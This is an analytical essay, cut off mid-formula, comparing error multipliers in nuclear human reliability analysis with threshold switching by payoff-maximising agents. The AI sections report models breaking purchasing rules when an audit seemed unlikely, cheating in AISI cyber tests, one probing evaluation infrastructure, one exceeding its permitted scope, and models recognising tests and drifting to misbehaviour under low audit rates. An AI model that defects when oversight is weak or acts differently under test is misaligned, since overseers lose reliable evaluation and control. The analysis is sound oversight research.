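# Graded error multipliers and threshold switching in strategic agents

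## Two ways a failure rate can change with conditions

Human reliability analysis is the branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will fail at a task. Its methods usually start from an error rate under ordinary conditions and adjust it for circumstances such as stress, poor training or lack of time. A separate tradition in economics treats deliberate rule-breaking as a choice that depends on what the person stands to gain. Both approaches yield a probability of failure that depends on conditions, but they differ on how it changes when conditions change.

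A machine operator's accident risk seems to rise gradually over a long shift. Folkard and Lombardi, who study work schedules, averaged the accident trends from three large studies. Apart from a small bump between the second and fifth hours, risk rose roughly exponentially, and in the twelfth hour it was more than double the average for the first eight. They put the extra risk of a whole twelve-hour shift at 27.5%. Matre, Skogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours*, found a similar increase of about 24% among people who worked over twelve hours a day, but no clear increase for days over eight hours, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Neither paper shows an hour at which operators go from almost never failing to almost always failing.

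Suppose an employee must get a second signature on every payment. For years they get it, because skipping it would save five minutes and could get them fired. Then a payment arrives that they could divert to a private account, and they skip the signature. The employee is as alert and competent as before. Only the stakes have changed, and the employee's behavior changed with them in a single step. An auditor would compute a failure rate of zero for the earlier years.

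### Rates, odds and multipliers

The probability of an event, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of occasions on which it would happen over many repetitions. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1. For rare events the two numbers are nearly equal, so a probability of 0.001 gives odds of about 0.001001. The difference grows as the probability rises. A probability of 0.6 cannot double, because the result would exceed 1, but a condition can double the corresponding odds from 1.5 to 3, which raises the probability to 0.75.

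The base error rate is the probability of failing at a task under ordinary conditions. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) defines a performance shaping factor as an aspect of the person, environment, organisation or task that worsens or improves performance, and so makes error more or less likely. Each factor has a multiplier, which is applied to the error rate or its odds. SPAR-H, a method from the nuclear industry, works this way. If the base error rate is 0.001 and poor training has a multiplier of 5, the estimated error rate is 0.005.

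Fatigue fits this scheme well. In the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason describes fatigue, fear, heat and noise as neither necessary nor sufficient for an error, though they make one more likely. This description is close to a definition of a multiplier greater than 1.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

The employee with the diverted payment does not fit so well, and another of Reason's distinctions explains why. In 1990 Reason separated slips and lapses, in which a person fails to carry out a sound plan, from mistakes, in which the person carries out a plan that is wrong. Deliberate violations are separate from both. *Reducing number entry errors* gives the example of a wrong figure in an expenses spreadsheet. The same figure could be a slip if the user hit the wrong key, a mistake if the user picked up the wrong receipts and copied them accurately,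 or a violation if the user entered it to get more money.

*An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) gives the equivalents from power plants. An operator who turns the wrong switch in a row of similar switches has slipped, and one who forgets to turn it has had a lapse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators believed that the reactor's cooling system was filling up completely with water, so they shut off the emergency injection that the core needed. This was a mistake, because they did what they intended but misunderstood the state of the plant. In the example of a violation, a procedure sends workers back and forth between two places, and they must change into and out of radiation protection gear on each trip. They learn that they can do everything at the far end in one visit, usually with no visible consequence, so they knowingly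 break the rule, but "without any intention of harm".

Errors and violations are worth separating even when they leave the plant in the same state. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, argues that errors are problems of handling information, that violations are problems of motivation, and that different types need different methods of risk management. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* summarises earlier research that similarly links violations more closely to attitudes and social factors, and errors to limits in cognitive ability. For example, clearer labels on the switches will prevent some slips, but they won't make it less of a nuisance to change in and out of protective gear.

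The boundary between the two is not always clear. Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, points out that people also break rules they have never understood, and that a shortcut can become so routine that nobody deliberates over it. A single condition can also affect failure rates in both ways, which makes its effect harder to quantify. An operator in a hurry is more likely to misread a gauge, and also has more to gain by skipping a check that takes ten minutes. The log records a missed check in either case, so an analyst who fits one multiplier for time pressure to that log combines a decline in performance with a response to incentives.

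### What makes an agent strategic

Defection here means deliberately breaking a rule or instruction because the agent expects to gain by it. The gain can be something other than money, such as saved effort or a higher test score. The term is narrower than violation, which also covers a worker who breaks a rule because two rules conflict.

Comparing uncertain gains and losses requires the expected payoff, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A bet that wins 20 with probability 0.25 and loses 4 with probability 0.75 has an expected payoff of 5 − 3 = 2. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it knows, such as "always run the check" or "run the check unless a customer is waiting". A strategic agent's behaviour depends on the payoffs, so it would act differently if it knew the payoffs were different.

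This is close to a formal definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adjust to a wider pipe.

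Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. Trying to go right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and trying to go left finds it with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese tries to go right.

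This small world has both kinds of change. As the ice gets a little worse, the mouse's error rate rises gradually, so it lands in the wrong square 25% of the time, then 30%, then 35%. Its choice of direction switches at a threshold. A mouse that knows the odds still heads right every time as the chance that the cheese lies to the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, but it heads left every time once that chance drops below one half.

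Calling an agent strategic is a claim about how its behaviour responds to payoffs. The mouse in the example need not reflect on its reasons or mean harm, and the workers with the protective gear also act strategically without malice. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) applies the same definition to AI systems and describes it as functional rather than phenomenal, meaning that it concerns what a system does and leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

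For AI systems, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, but usually not the frozen policy it produces, because a frozen policy generally does not adapt to changes in the world. A language model with fixed weights is harder to classify because its instructions can include new information about the payoffs. A fixed policy can still comply when the described gain is small and defect when it is large. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model behaves this way.

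### The skipped check

In this example, an agent must run a check before each job. Running the check has a payoff of 0, and skipping it gains the agent G if it isn't caught. An overseer catches a skipped check with probability 0.1, in which case the agent loses 90 instead of gaining G.

| Action | What happens | Probability | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the check | The job proceeds | 1 | 0 |
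| Skip the check | The overseer misses it | 0.9 | G |
| Skip the check | The overseer catches it | 0.1 | −90 |

The expected gain from defection is the agent's expected payoff from skipping the check minus its expected payoff from running it. The threshold is the value of G at which this gain turns from negative to positive, and threshold switching is an abrupt change from compliance to defection at that point. In the basic version, the agent knows all the numbers, and the overseer's detection rate stays at 0.1 whatever the agent does. An agent may also forget the check, which is a lapse. Lapses have their own base error rate, which need not depend on G.

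### Mild tests and harsher deployment

Suppose a tester watches the agent do 1,000 jobs that offer small gains and sees two missed checks. If these are lapses, the tester can estimate the rate at about 0.002, apply a multiplier of 3 for the heavier workload in deployment, and plan for 0.006. The estimate may be off by some factor, but the mild conditions still provide information about the harsh ones. If the agent were instead choosing whether to defect, and G were below the threshold in every test, the tester would see no defections and could conclude only that the threshold is above the gains offered, even after a million more jobs with the same small gains.

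People who test AI systems are often in this position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation gap between pre-deployment tests and real-world conduct, which affects estimates of both what systems can do and how they tend to behave. Benchmarks may leave out incentives and permissions, among other things, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). The test itself can also be one of the conditions that matter. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs that a model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In the example of the skipped check, an agent that recognises a test has reason to put its chance of getting caught well above 0.1.

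A mild test can miss large differences between agents. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told twelve language models to buy toner under a rule that required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the rule was firmly worded and no penalty was mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast both complied every time. When the models were also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Grok still complied every time, but Gemini's compliance fell to 34%.

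The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of violation. His account predicts a breach here, since a certain saving of $2,400 outweighs a small chance of a fine of the same amount. It does not explain why Gemini complied when nobody mentioned a fine. Okamoto and colleagues think that a stated penalty turns a prohibition into a price, so the wording may have mattered as much as the amounts. Whatever the mechanism, a tester who ran only the version without a fine would have rated the two models equal.

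AI agents have also broken rules when the prompt mentioned no fines or savings. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in 2026 cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), five models broke the task rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases, and it notes that "cheating" need not imply deceptive intent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines another AISI test, in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

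A figure like 14.1% could come from a model that breaks the rules more or less at random in one run out of seven, or from one that breaks them nearly every time in the seventh of runs where the honest route is hardest and almost never elsewhere. AISI describes one task that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible, where the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. This is what one would expect if blocked tasks caused the cheating, but one case cannot establish that they do.

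An incentive factor is a term in a failure model that represents what the agent gains or loses by failing. Can it multiply a base error rate, as stress and training do, or does it need a different mathematical form? And when a tester pools many conditions into a single failure rate, how far can that average be from the rate in the few conditions where the agent gains most by breaking the rule?

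## How human reliability analysis multiplies error rates

Idaho National Laboratory developed the SPAR-H method (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors. The current manual, NUREG/CR-6883, dates from 2005. SPAR-H is based mainly on THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. A THERP analyst searches long tables for the task most like the one at hand and uses its error rate. Boring and Blackman describe this matching as inflexible and prone to mismatches, and note that THERP takes considerable training. A SPAR-H analyst works with only two kinds of task and eight performance shaping factors.

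### From a base rate to an estimate

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012) divides the analysis into five steps. The analyst first decides whether the failure involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting a confusing set of alarms to deciding to act, and has a base error rate of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision, such as by pressing a button, and has a base error rate of 0.001. Operators rarely act without thinking, so the analyst normally estimates both probabilities and adds them.

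In the second step, the analyst rates the eight factors. A nominal rating stands for ordinary conditions and has a multiplier of 1. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to choose another level only if they know enough to judge the factor and it clearly affects performance in the case at hand. The table below lists the 2005 values, which apply to both diagnosis and action unless marked otherwise.

| Factor | Levels worse than nominal | Levels better than nominal |
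| --- | --- | --- |
| Available time | Inadequate: failure probability set to 1; barely adequate: 10 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2 | None |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 (diagnosis only) |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 for diagnosis, 3 for action | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5 | Organised by symptom: 0.5 (diagnosis only) |
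| Ergonomics | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: failure probability set to 1; degraded: 5 | None |
| Work processes | Poor: 2 for diagnosis, 5 for action | Good: 0.8 for diagnosis, 0.5 for action |

The third step is to multiply the base error rate by the multiplier for each condition. If a poorly trained operator has to use a badly designed control panel, the estimated error rate for the action is 0.001 × 3 × 10 = 0.03.

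The fourth step allows for dependence, which means that someone who has just failed at one task is more likely to fail at the next. Under "high dependence", an error probability P becomes (1 + P)/2, so even a very reliable action fails about half the time after an earlier failure. Finally, the analyst checks that the estimate is not implausibly small. The manual's suggested minimum is 0.00001.

### Three bad conditions at once

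Suppose a crew has to diagnose a highly complex reactor fault under extreme stress, with barely enough time. SPAR-H assigns these conditions multipliers of 5, 5 and 10. Multiplied by the base error rate of 0.01, they give an estimated probability of misdiagnosis of 0.01 × 250 = 2.5, which is impossible. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), a review for the NRC, notes that SPAR-H's multiplication can produce such results.

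The manual has a correction for cases with three or more factors worse than nominal. Write b for the base error rate and M for the product of the multipliers. The corrected probability is

P = bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

For the crew, this gives 2.5 / (0.01 × 249 + 1) = 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72.

The formula multiplies the odds of failure by exactly M. To see this, rewrite the denominator as 1 − b + bM. The probability of success is then

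1 − P = (1 − b) / (1 − b + bM)

Dividing P by 1 − P cancels the denominators and leaves

P / (1 − P) = M × b / (1 − b)

The left side is the odds of failure under the bad conditions, and b / (1 − b) is the odds under ordinary ones. The crew's odds of failure start at 1/99 and rise to 250/99, or about 2.53, which corresponds to the same probability of 0.72. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each condition shifts the log of the odds by a fixed amount. (Logit choice, a model of decisions, has the same form with expected payoffs in place of stress and training.)

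The next table compares the plain product with the corrected probability for a diagnosis.

| Product of multipliers, M | Plain product, 0.01 × M | Corrected probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| 2,500 | 25.00 | 0.96 |

The correction hardly matters while errors remain rare. But two bad factors can be enough to push the plain product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. A diagnosis with no procedures and misleading displays, for example, has M = 50 × 50 = 2,500. Following the rule of three literally also gives strange results. Incomplete procedures (20) and extreme stress (5) give a plain product of exactly 1, or certain failure. If the problem is also moderately complex (2), there are three bad factors, so the correction applies and the estimate falls to 0.67. The crew then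 appears more reliable on a harder task. Using the correction in every case avoids this.

Other formulas also keep the error probability below 1. One is 1 − (1 − b)^M, which treats a multiplier of 250 as 250 independent chances to make the same error. For the crew, it gives 0.92 instead of 0.72. Both formulas give nearly the same result as the plain product when errors are rare, so data from ordinary operations would do little to show which is right in an emergency.

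### Where the numbers came from

Boring and Blackman wrote their history because the manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. They trace the base rate for diagnosis to a THERP entry for control room staff who have 30 minutes to identify an abnormal event. The base rate for action comes partly from a 1975 reactor safety study, which put the chance of activating a switch by mistake at 0.001. THERP lists similar rates for tasks such as reading a digital indicator or choosing a clearly labelled valve.

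Several multipliers are ratios between THERP entries. In THERP, the probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.1 after 20 minutes, 0.01 after 30 minutes and 0.001 after an hour. Dividing the first and last figures by the 30-minute figure gives the multipliers of 10 and 0.1 for available time. THERP has no factor for complexity, so the developers used the number of alarms sounding at once as a stand-in. The error rate is 0.001 for three alarms, 0.002 for four and 0.005 for six, so moderate complexity got a multiplier of 2 and high complexity a multiplier of 5. It is unknown whether a task that is complex for some other reason has the same effect as three extra alarms.

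Other values rest on expert judgment. THERP mostly omitted conditions that improve performance, so when the developers added them in 1999, they had to extrapolate, and they kept most of the reductions in error rates small. For poor training, the closest THERP entries suggest doubling the error rate, whereas SPAR-H multiplies it by 10 for diagnosis and 3 for action. Some values also changed a lot between editions. The multiplier for missing procedures was 10 in 1995 and is now 50. The multiplier for an operator being unfit for duty was 25 in 1995, but later editions assume certain failure.

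Swain and Guttmann (1980) say in the draft THERP handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, that most of their error rates are extrapolations from related tasks, some only marginally related, or their own best judgment. They call this reliance on judgment regrettable but think the field has to start somewhere. Sandia National Labs published the final version in 1983.

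A multiplier of 5 is at best a rough figure. Errors also compound when multipliers are multiplied together. If three multipliers are each twice what they should be, their product is eight times what it should be.

### Do the factors multiply?

Even if each multiplier were correct, multiplying them together might be wrong. Boring and Blackman repeat the manual's warning that the underlying data may not behave multiplicatively and that the factors may not act independently.

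Whether the effects of two conditions multiply depends on how the error comes about. Suppose an operator sets a valve wrongly with probability 0.1 and then fails to notice with probability 0.1, so an unnoticed mistake has probability 0.01. If stress doubles the chance of setting the valve wrongly and noise doubles the chance of not noticing, that probability rises to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is four times the original rate, while either condition alone would have doubled it.

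Now suppose the operator can get the setting wrong in two separate ways, by misreading the gauge or by misremembering the target. Each has probability 0.005, for a total of about 0.01. Glare doubles the first probability and fatigue doubles the second. Either condition alone raises the total to about 0.015, and both together raise it to about 0.02, because the increases add. Multiplying the original total by 1.5 for each condition would give 0.0225, which is too high, and the gap widens quickly as the effects get larger.

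IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, uses both operations. Its full name is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment. As Baweja and colleagues explain, it gives three of its factors a special status: whether the information is available and reliable, how complex the task is, and how familiar the situation is. Each of these has its own error probability, and the analyst computes the chance that at least one of the errors occurs. If two of them have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the combined probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298. Seventeen other factors have weights, which work like multipliers but add together. In symbols,

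P = [1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

Here the b's are the error probabilities from the three special factors, the w's are the weights of the other factors, and R allows for the chance that someone catches the error in time. The analyst repeats the calculation for each kind of mental failure, such as not detecting a signal or making a poor decision, and then computes the chance that at least one occurs.

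Using the crew's multipliers of 10, 5 and 5 as weights in the second bracket gives 1 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 18. A base rate of 0.01 then becomes 0.18, compared with 2.5 for the plain product and 0.72 after the correction. IDHEAS-ECA would not give this estimate for the crew, because it has its own weights and handles complexity in the first bracket. Depending on the formula, though, the same three judgments can mean a failure in about one case in six or nearly three in four. Adding the weights can also produce an invalid probability, since a base rate of 0.1 would become 1.8.

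The NRC commissioned the review by Baweja and colleagues to find out whether the IDHEAS-ECA formula had a good technical basis. The reviewers read the documentation of older methods and interviewed eight of the nine developers and researchers they contacted. None of the older methods separated special factors from the rest in a comparable way. Most used multiplication, but the developers had no strong views on whether this was right and generally attributed it to historical convention. The few papers that had tested the question seemed to favour addition. Baweja and colleagues did not consider the matter settled and recommended experiments that vary three factors at a time. In *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, published in 2021, the NRC had listed the combined effect of several factors as a topic that needed further research.

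Such experiments are hard to run when errors are rare. If the base rate is 0.01 and two conditions each double it, multiplication predicts 0.04 for both together and addition predicts 0.03. Even an experimenter who knew the other rates exactly would need about 2,500 trials under the combined conditions for a good chance of telling the two predictions apart. If each condition instead multiplies the rate by 5, the predictions are 0.25 and 0.09, and a few dozen trials would be enough. Severe conditions are therefore the most informative, but they are the hardest to create. Swain and Guttmann had little data on extreme stress, and Boring and Blackman mention the ethical problems of collecting more.

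Whether factors are independent is a separate question from whether their effects multiply. Stress and time pressure, for example, often occur together, but their effects could still multiply perfectly. Most of the developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed believed the factors were related. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, found overlaps in almost every set of factors in use, though few methods could account for them.

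Overlapping factors can be counted twice when an analyst estimates multipliers from past incidents. If complex tasks also tend to be stressful, a multiplier for complexity will include some of the effect of stress, and applying a separate multiplier for stress counts that part again. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) estimates the size of this error, using a correlation of 0.588 between stress and complexity from an earlier analysis of incident reports at Korean plants. Suppose errors are five times as common in highly complex situations, and let x be the true multiplier for complexity. If the two multipliers vary by similar amounts, the typical multiplier for the stress that comes with that complexity is 1 + 0.588(x − 1). The product of the two must be 5, so x is about 2.59.

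By the same reasoning, the multiplier of 5 for extreme stress also falls to 2.59. An analyst who rated both factors at the top level would then multiply the base rate by about 6.7 instead of 25. I would not put much weight on 2.59, because the calculation assumes that multipliers follow a normal distribution, which is hard to believe of a quantity that can't be negative. Incident reports may also overstate or understate how often the conditions coincide in ordinary work. But if SPAR-H's multipliers contain this kind of overlap, the resulting error could easily be larger than the difference between one level of a factor and the next.

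### Jumps that come from limits on capacity

SPAR-H's estimate of error probability can jump abruptly. If everything else is nominal, the probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.1 when time is barely adequate, but the analyst sets it to 1 instead of using a multiplier when time is inadequate. For an action, the same step raises the estimate from 0.01 to 1. Whaley and colleagues define these levels by the time margin, which is the time available minus the time required. The margin is zero when time is barely adequate and negative when it is inadequate, so the estimate jumps as soon as the crew is even slightly short of time.

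The guidance describes extreme stress in similar terms, as the point at which most people's performance deteriorates drastically, or the "stress performance cliff". It calls extreme stress qualitatively different from high stress, but the multiplier only rises from 2 to 5, which is a smaller increase than that language suggests. THERP gives a failure probability of 0.25 for diagnosis under extreme stress, compared with 0.05 in SPAR-H. Whaley and colleagues also note that people have succeeded under such conditions, and that a little stress can improve performance.

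These jumps look like threshold switching on a graph, but they have a different cause. A crew that runs out of time is still trying to find the fault, so ten more minutes would help but a larger bonus would not. The employee who skips the second signature to divert a payment would still skip it with more time, but not for a smaller payment. A sudden rise in failures is therefore weak evidence that an agent is strategic. A better test is to change what the agent stands to gain while keeping the task equally difficult.

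Some of the jump at inadequate time also comes from the coarse levels. Crews differ in how long they take, and nobody knows exactly how much time they will have. The 2021 IDHEAS-G methodology therefore treats both the time required and the time available as uncertain, and calculates the chance that the first exceeds the second. Suppose the time crews need is normally distributed, with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 4 minutes. About 16% of crews will run out of time if they have 24 minutes, 50% if they have 20, and 84% if they have 16. The overall failure rate changes smoothly with the time available, even though each crew has a sharp limit.

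### Where multipliers work best

Multipliers are most believable for routine tasks that people repeat often and have no reason to fail at. An operator who opens and closes labelled valves all day might reach for the neighbouring valve, misread a label or lose their place in the list, though each of these is unlikely. When many small causes act independently, the total error rate is close to the sum of their separate rates. If fatigue doubles each rate, the total doubles too, and the analyst doesn't need to know which causes matter most.

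Repetition makes the base rate measurable. If operators make 10 errors in 10,000 valve operations, the estimate is 0.001, and the true rate probably lies between about 0.0005 and 0.0018, which is a narrow range by the standards of this field. The operator also gains nothing by opening the wrong valve, so there is no reason to expect errors to concentrate on the days when they would do the most damage. A rate from ordinary days is therefore a reasonable starting point for an unusual one.

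The estimates can be useful even when they are imprecise. Swain and Guttmann thought theirs were good enough to compare designs or procedures within a plant, and to roughly compare different plants. For example, poor ergonomics multiplies the error rate for an action by 10, and low training multiplies it by 3. If a control room has both problems and the plant can fix only one this year, fixing the ergonomics looks like the better choice, even if both multipliers are too high by half.

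### People who mean to do the right thing

The 1980 draft of Swain and Guttmann's handbook does not deal with malevolent behaviour, which they define as deliberate and calculated to do harm, and therefore not error. The handbook is about "people who intend to do the correct thing but sometimes fail in this intent".

This leaves out many deliberate breaches. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason notes that the people responsible usually do not intend the bad outcome that sometimes follows. One of his cases is Chernobyl, where operators broke safety rules in 1986 to finish testing a backup source of power for the emergency cooling pumps. Saboteurs and terrorists are the exception, because they also want the damage. The employee who diverts a payment wants the money, and the company's loss is a side effect, so the employee is neither trying to do the correct thing nor trying to cause harm.

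Swain and Guttmann warn analysts not to assume that people will always follow instructions, and the draft includes estimated probabilities that workers will not use written procedures or will misuse them. It also lists rewards, recognition and benefits among the performance shaping factors. An analyst can therefore include some rule-breaking as a rate, as long as the workers' reasons for breaking the rules stay about the same.

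None of SPAR-H's eight factors measures what the operator would gain by failing. The closest is stress, because Whaley and colleagues count a perceived threat of serious financial consequences as high stress, with a multiplier of 2. Using this multiplier means predicting that worried operators perform worse. That might well be right for a crew that could lose the plant, but the employee with the diverted payment may be calm.

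## Why an agent that maximises expected payoff switches abruptly

In the example of the skipped check, running the check pays 0, so the expected gain from defection is just the expected payoff from skipping it:

0.9G − 0.1 × 90 = 0.9G − 9

The expected gain from skipping a check is zero when G = 10. At G = 9.9 it is −0.09, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher expected payoff runs every check. At G = 10.1 it is 0.09, and the same agent skips every check. A 2% rise in G therefore moves the rate of skipped checks from 0 to 1.

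More generally, if the overseer catches a skipped check with probability p and the penalty is L, defection has the higher expected payoff when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. The threshold for G is therefore pL/(1 − p), and p and L have thresholds too. If G is 20 and L is 90, the agent skips the check whenever p is below 20/110, or about 0.18. An agent can therefore switch even if G stays the same, for example because an auditor went on leave and p fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

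### The payoff is continuous but the action jumps

The agent's highest expected payoff is the larger of 0 and 0.9G − 9. It stays at 0 until G reaches 10 and then rises by 0.9 for each extra unit of G, so its graph has a corner at 10 but no jump. The agent's action switches abruptly at 10, but the payoff doesn't jump because the two actions are worth almost the same to the agent near the threshold. At G = 10.1, running the check anyway would lower its expected payoff by only 0.09.

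The overseer can lose far more. If a skipped check does 1,000 worth of damage on average, the overseer's expected loss per job goes from 0 to 1,000 at the threshold. The overseer's payoff can jump like this because the agent isn't maximising it.

Claude Berge proved a general result of this kind in 1959, now called the maximum theorem. Levin and Rangel (2001) explain it for economics students in *Useful Math for Microeconomics*. The theorem assumes that the payoff changes continuously with the action and the conditions, and that the set of available actions also changes continuously. The set must also be closed and bounded, which excludes problems with no best answer, such as picking the largest number below 1. Under these assumptions, the best attainable payoff changes continuously. The best action can jump, but only where the old and new actions are equally good, which in the example is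 at G = 10.

A shopper in Levin and Rangel's notes switches in the same way. The shopper has 10 to spend on two goods and values a unit of each equally. The first good costs 1. If the second costs 0.99, the shopper buys only the second, and if it costs 1.01, only the first. Beker's *Theorem of the Maximum and Envelope Theorem* gives an even shorter example, in which the payoff is xy², where x is the condition and the agent picks y between −1 and 1. The best y is 0 when x is negative, and either −1 or 1 when x is positive. The best attainable payoff is therefore 0 or x, whichever is larger, and it has the same shape as in the skipped check.

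The theorem allows jumps but does not require them. Levin and Rangel also give two conditions that together rule jumps out. Every compromise between two available actions must also be available, and a compromise between two equally good actions must be better than both. There is then only one best action at a time, and it moves continuously. An agent that can only run a check or skip it does not meet the first condition, because it has no compromise available.

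If the available actions change abruptly, the best payoff can jump too. An employee who finds a manager's password can do things that were impossible the day before, and may be much better off as a result.

### Becker's calculation

The use of this calculation for rule-breaking goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who meant it to cover everything from murder to tax evasion and traffic violations. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than the utility they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. (Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome.) The expected utility of the offence is

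EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, including any non-monetary satisfaction, p is the probability of conviction, and f is the punishment converted into money. On this account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but different benefits and costs.

Becker's offender incurs the penalty f when caught but keeps the gain Y, whereas the agent in the skipped check loses its gain G if the overseer catches it. If the agent kept G either way, its expected payoff would be G − 9 and the threshold would be 9. For a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average payoff, the difference also changes the effect of more frequent detection. In Becker's version, doubling either the detection rate or the penalty raises the threshold from 9 to 18. In the skipped check, doubling the penalty raises it from 10 to 20, but doubling the detection rate raises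 it to 22.5.

Becker cites a common view among judges and others that the likelihood of conviction deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like taking risks. Another possible reason, suggested by the skipped check, is that offenders often lose the proceeds when caught.

Becker treats the total number of offences in a society as a smooth function of the average probability of conviction, the average punishment and other influences. The total can be smooth even if each person switches abruptly, as long as their thresholds differ. If 1,000 employees have thresholds spread evenly from 5 to 15, about 490 defect at G = 9.9 and about 510 at G = 10.1.

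### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that the agent goes from never defecting to always defecting at G = 10 depends on five premises:

1. The agent's preferences stay the same when the payoffs change.
2. The agent chooses between separate actions with nothing in between.
3. The agent knows the odds.
4. The agent always takes the action with the higher expected payoff, however small the difference.
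5. The agent does not treat any action as forbidden at every price.

Preferences can change with experience. Suppose a worker dislikes skipping checks, and the discomfort reduces the payoff from skipping one by 9, but halves with each skipped check. The threshold starts at 20, because 0.9 × 20 = 9 + 9. The worker turns down an offer of 14 and accepts one of 21, which lowers the threshold to 15. They then accept an offer of 16, which lowers it to 12.5, so they would now accept the 14 they first turned down. The threshold is sharp at every moment, but a measurement that was correct at the start would now be too high.

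An agent can be uncertain about the odds and still switch at a single threshold. If it thinks the detection rate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, it can use the average, and its threshold is still 10. Becker says that the approach does not assume perfect knowledge. But if the agent's estimate is 0.05 on half the jobs and 0.15 on the others, its threshold is 4.7 on the first half and 15.9 on the second. An observer who can't see the estimates will see it skip half the checks at any G between those values.

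The assumption that the agent always maximises expected payoff is least plausible near the threshold, where a wrong choice barely lowers that payoff. If the agent made more mistakes when the stakes were small, as in the logit choice model, its defection rate would rise gradually through 0.5 at G = 10.

AI training departs from exact maximising in another way. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's calculation to a language model that learns from rewards while an auditor checks some of its answers. The model can answer properly, or it can misbehave, for example by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. Misbehaving has an extra benefit Ω, but if the auditor catches it, the model's reward is lower by D. If the auditor checks a share a of the answers, the model's expected payoff is

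(probability of answering properly) × (aD − Ω) + a constant

The expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probability of answering properly, so the best probability is 1 if aD is greater than Ω and 0 if it is smaller. For example, with D = 50 and Ω = 6, the threshold is an audit rate a of 0.12. However, Agarwal and colleagues note that AI agents do not change their behaviour immediately, because training adjusts it in small steps. If the audit rate fell from 0.13 to 0.11 and stayed there, the model would drift towards misbehaving during training. The threshold would still exist, as the audit rate at which the drift changes direction.

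### Choosing how much to violate

The premise that actions are separate affects the shape of the response most, because many violations come in degrees. An inspector can skip a tenth of a checklist or all of it. Let x be the share of the check that the agent skips, from 0 to 1. The agent gains Gx if the overseer misses the violation, which still happens with probability 0.9.

Suppose first that the penalty is proportional to x. The expected gain is

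0.9Gx − 9x = x(0.9G − 9)

The best choice is x = 0 if the bracket is negative and x = 1 if it is positive. The agent still jumps between the two at G = 10, even though it could choose any value in between. An agent that can skip the whole check with any probability also jumps there, because its expected gain is that probability times the same bracket.

Now suppose that the penalty is 90x², so that small omissions get light treatment and large ones cost disproportionately more. The expected gain is

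0.9Gx − 9x²

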